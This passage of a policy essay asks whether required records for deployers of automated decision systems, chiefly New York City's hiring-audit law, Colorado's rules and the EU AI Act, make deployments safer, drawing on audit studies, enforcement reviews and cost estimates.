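Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these assessors agree only a little more than two people guessing at the same rates would. The figure is rough because it is based on 40 claims, but it is low enough to make the company wary of relying on either assessor alone.

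The ten disagreements are more useful than the score. One assessor may have accepted any claim backed by a test, while the other also required the test to cover the current version, in which case they need a clearer rule. A statistician would need to settle a disagreement about whether 300 CVs are enough.

Assessors can agree closely and still assess the records badly. Two people who only check whether each record exists will agree almost perfectly, and both will miss a test that covers the wrong version of the system. To find out how good its assessors are, an organisation should put a few known faults into a copy of the file, such as an outdated test or an alarm that goes to someone without the authority to act, and count how many each assessor finds.

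## Whether required records make deployments safer

A company that plants known faults in its own files, to see whether its assessors find them, already wants to know how good its records are. A law also has to work on companies that would prefer not to know. The argument for requiring every deployer to keep a minimum set of records has four premises:

1. Making the records leads deployers to find faults they would otherwise miss.
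2. The records let other people detect harm and correct it.
3. A common minimum works better than letting each organisation choose.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

The first premise alone would give a bank or hospital a good reason to keep records, but it would not justify requiring them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires a very small set of records. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*.

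The audit compares groups by their "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching that law, although it might breach others.

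For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of the employers hire Cornell University students, so other parts of the job market may differ. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

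The researchers couldn't show that any particular employer had broken the law, although these numbers make it look as if about 95% of them had. An employer without a published report might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit it had paid for. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or put everything on a page that nobody could find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell the lawful reasons from the unlawful ones.

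### Whether deployers find faults when they have to look

Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The auditors were speaking from memory and sell audits, but if they are right, the law led employers to discover problems that some of them then hid.

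At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair its recruiters are without the tools.

A required audit can also be nearly worthless. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The audits came in 44 reports, and 16% of those used "test data" instead of data on real applicants. Some auditors generated the scores with a random number function, so their results did not show how the tool treats anyone.

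Most reports used real applicants, but the law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The University of Michigan found the weakness in its sepsis model by testing the model on its own patients, and pooled data can't show how a system performs at one organisation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing ratios for a single position from ratios for many positions combined.

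Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be drivers, and the tool advances 60 men and 30 women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply to be receptionists, and it advances 30 men and 60 women. For each job, one sex advances at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. When the two jobs are combined, 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1 and the large disparity within each job is hidden.

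Missing data causes a similar problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women might also have screened 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28%.

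This is the best evidence for the objection that companies write required records only to meet the requirement. A law can make that harder by requiring recent cases from the deployer's own use, separate results for each job and a list of failures. Someone could still invent the list, but inventing 18 scanned CVs that an assessor can rerun takes much more work than inventing a percentage.

### Whether anyone else uses the records

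The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

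The comptroller's staff could find those problems because employers had published the audits, so the records were useful to a careful reader. The second premise therefore depends on competent people reading the records, and a law that requires records doesn't ensure that they will.

Enforcement also relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Even a working hotline would have helped only people who suspected a problem, and rejected applicants rarely know how a tool treated everyone else.

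The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The early results may therefore understate what the law could achieve with serious enforcement.

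Neither academic study shows whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues say the published audits can't show this because of null compliance. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

The sepsis studies and the hospital survey don't settle the question either, because none of them compared patients in hospitals that had to keep records with patients in hospitals that didn't. The public papers on the insurance regulators' pilot describe the forms but don't report whether policyholders were treated better.

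A useful study of a hiring law would send matched applications from fictional candidates to employers covered and not covered by the law, before and after it took effect. The EU's rules allow a similar comparison, because a hiring tool already in service before December 2027 will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Researchers could compare employers whose tools entered service just before the deadline with those whose tools entered service just after. They would need to start measuring before the deadline and account for employers that rushed to deploy tools in time to be exempt.

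### Whether a common minimum beats free choice

Many organisations do little when they are free to choose. In 2023, some US hospitals were using predictive models without having tested them for accuracy or bias. New York State's AI policy let state agencies decide what counted as responsible use. More than a year later, the state's technology office still had no inventory of the AI systems that agencies used, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

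Voluntary testing and publication also put honest employers at a disadvantage. An employer that tests its tool and publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 looks worse than a competitor that never tested. Requiring both to test and publish removes that disadvantage, but only if somebody makes the competitor comply.

The risk is that deployers do only what the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required sex and race categories. The law also requires the date on which the employer first used the tool, but 86% of audits omitted it. The researchers could find 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

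Even then, they struggled to compare the years because they couldn't tell without version numbers whether a tool had changed. A common format would have helped, and no employer can create one alone. This seems a stronger argument for a common minimum than the hope that it will make reluctant companies careful.

### Tools that fall outside the law

A minimum set of required records doesn't help with systems that the rules don't cover. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same product in ways that look identical to applicants, but only one may need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

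Some employers were probably right that New York City's AI bias audit law did not apply to them. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law*, an employer can properly stay outside the law by ensuring that human managers play the predominant role in decisions. But an employer can also claim that humans play this role when its recruiters follow the tool's ranking almost every time.

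Wright and colleagues would base the scope on the tool's purpose, which would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. This approach would also cover some harmless tools. Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed rules set by people, such as an eligibility cut-off, because such tools exercise no discretion.

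An exemption for tools that use simple fixed rules would be too broad. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The company's system had automatically screened out all older applicants, which a simple fixed rule can do. It would be safer to base exemptions on the decision a tool affects, and to exempt, for example, tools that only schedule interviews.

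### What the records cost

One cost estimate for the EU's rules is €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the European Commission but doesn't name the source document. According to Mills, the estimate covers systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and others will cost more. The article doesn't separate providers' costs from deployers', so the figure isn't a reliable budget for a bank's or employer's own records.

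The invented logistics company's first test gives a rough idea of what one record costs. The test needed 900 CVs from qualified applicants that two recruiters had both accepted. If half of all applicants are qualified, the recruiters had to read about 1,800 CVs. At ten minutes per CV, that takes the two of them 600 hours in total, which costs €21,000 at €35 an hour. This is about €1 for each of the 20,000 applications the company receives in a year.

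An employer with 500 applications a year would pay €42 per application for the same test. The employer couldn't run it, though, because it would receive about ten scanned CVs a year and need 60 years to collect 300 from qualified applicants. Its recruiters could read all 500 applications in 83 hours, so it would do better to drop the tool or use it only to decide which CVs to read first.

Testing also has smaller benefits at smaller employers. When the logistics company retested the tool after the vendor's update and lowered the cutoff, it spared about 35 qualified people a year from being ranked too low. At an employer one-fortieth the size, the same fault would affect about one person a year. A uniform test requirement would therefore not be worthwhile for small employers, even if it is for large ones.

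This arithmetic covers one invented system, and there is no comparable estimate for a full set. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's Department of Law hadn't published any quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The complaint is fair, and supporters of required records need such an analysis too, because without one they can't show that the fourth premise is true.

### Candid findings in lawsuits

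A deployer that looks for faults creates evidence that it knew about them. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 in New York City gives the EEOC and rejected applicants a reason to investigate. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection from liability (a safe harbour) to employers that publish what the city requires.

The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose an employer thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the full year's penalty, and that a discrimination lawsuit would cost $1 million. Hiding the audit then has an expected cost of $54,750, so publishing costs more if it raises the chance of a lawsuit by more than about 5.5 percentage points. In the law's first two years, the chance of a penalty was probably far below 10%, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

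A lawsuit may cost an employer less than the city's maximum penalty for a year, as it did for iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000. But a case with many claimants could cost far more, and employers' lawyers have to plan for that.

DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged" review of their audits with outside lawyers. Legal privilege generally lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, which may encourage employers to look for gaps. But it also protects a company that finds a fault and ignores it, and the recruiters and testers who need to know about the fault may never see the review.

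Missing records carry legal risks too. In Colorado, an employer needs evidence of what a recruiter read to show that she reached her own decision. More generally, a deployer that found a fault and fixed it within a month can defend itself better than one that never looked. A deployer that expects to find faults and doesn't intend to fix them has the most to fear from a candid record, and it won't provide one under a voluntary system.

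### Colorado's repeal and the EU's delay

After industry criticism, constitutional challenges and recommendations from a state working group, Colorado's lawmakers replaced the 2024 act that required impact assessments, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law firm Mintz, cited in the article, thinks the new law moves the focus from the technology to its outcomes. The new law covers a wider range of technology but doesn't require impact assessments, so deployers have to record less about each system.

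There is a reasonable case for the change. An impact assessment is a prediction by an organisation that usually wants to use the system. A notice after an adverse decision goes to the person affected, who knows her own circumstances and has a reason to check the result. If the organisation used the wrong income figure, she is more likely to notice than whoever wrote the assessment.

The case for keeping assessments is that notices come too late for the first people harmed and show each person only their own case. A woman who learns that a tool ranked her low can correct her employment history, but she can't tell whether it ranked most women low. New York City's experience with complaints suggests that Colorado shouldn't rely on complaints to reveal such patterns.

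On balance, Colorado gave up something useful when it dropped the required assessment, which might have made an employer ask whether its tool would treat women unfairly. A test on the employer's own applicants would have been more useful because it would have helped to answer that question, but Colorado's new law doesn't require one either.

Businesses still consider the new rules too demanding. Crenshaw wanted at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appeared. He also objected that the October draft made deployers name each source of personal data and was written as if they knew where their vendors' data came from. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups objected to the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws. The objection about vendors' data is persuasive, since a deployer can't record what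 its vendor won't disclose. A rule could instead require the deployer to ask the vendor and keep the answer.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the delay mainly gave the EU more time. Mills similarly points out that companies got an extra 16 months to comply, but at the same cost.

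Article 26 will require much the same conduct from deployers in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. The delay has some value, because technical standards and official guidance were late, and a company that creates its records before the standards and guidance exist may have to redo them.

The 16-month delay reduced the burden for some deployers, because systems already in service when the rules take effect are exempt, and a later start means there are more of them. People assessed with those systems lose the protection of Article 26 for as long as the exemption lasts, which could be much longer than the delay itself.

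### Shorter sets, scaling, registers and protection

Which records a law requires matters more than how many. A shorter list of required records would reduce costs, but New York City's was about as short as a list can be, and employers still withheld the records or filled them with useless numbers. If a legislature could require only three records, sensible choices would be a test on the deployer's own cases, logs that identify the version of the system used for each decision, and the name of someone who can stop the system. An assessor can check these by repeating the test, tracing a decision, and asking that person to switch the system off.

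Scaling the requirements by risk would help the employer with 500 applicants, but companies might rate their own systems as low-risk, as insurers can under the US regulators' forms. A law could limit this by basing the risk level on the type of decision and on facts that are easy to count, such as how many people a system scores each year. Size alone would be a poor test, because an inaccurate risk score at a small clinic can lead to a patient's death. A small deployer of a high-risk system could use a shared test run by a trade association, provided the association reports the results separately for each deployer's type of case.

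Public registers would solve the practical problems that took researchers hundreds of hours. Some employers overwrote earlier audit results by posting each new audit at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the regulator, which would publish them in one place, and that old versions stay available. They also recommend a standard format with version numbers.

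A register of audits alone wouldn't end null compliance, since an employer that filed nothing might have a lawful reason. To close that gap, every employer above a certain size would have to file a short declaration that it uses no such tool, that it uses one and has filed the audit, or that it considers its tool exempt for a stated reason. Anyone could then see that a missing declaration was a violation, and a false declaration would be easier to punish than silence. Registers still depend on honest reporting. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's latest annual list had a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or simply reporting more of it.

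Publishing more would also make employers more afraid of lawsuits, so a register works best with some protection for candid findings. Full immunity would go too far, because people a tool had already harmed could lose their best evidence. A narrower rule could stop claimants from using a test report against a deployer that promptly gave the report to the regulator, fixed the fault by a deadline and offered the people affected a fresh decision. Claimants could still obtain the logs and run their own analysis. A deployer that missed the deadline would lose the protection, so ignoring a known fault would no longer be the cheapest choice.
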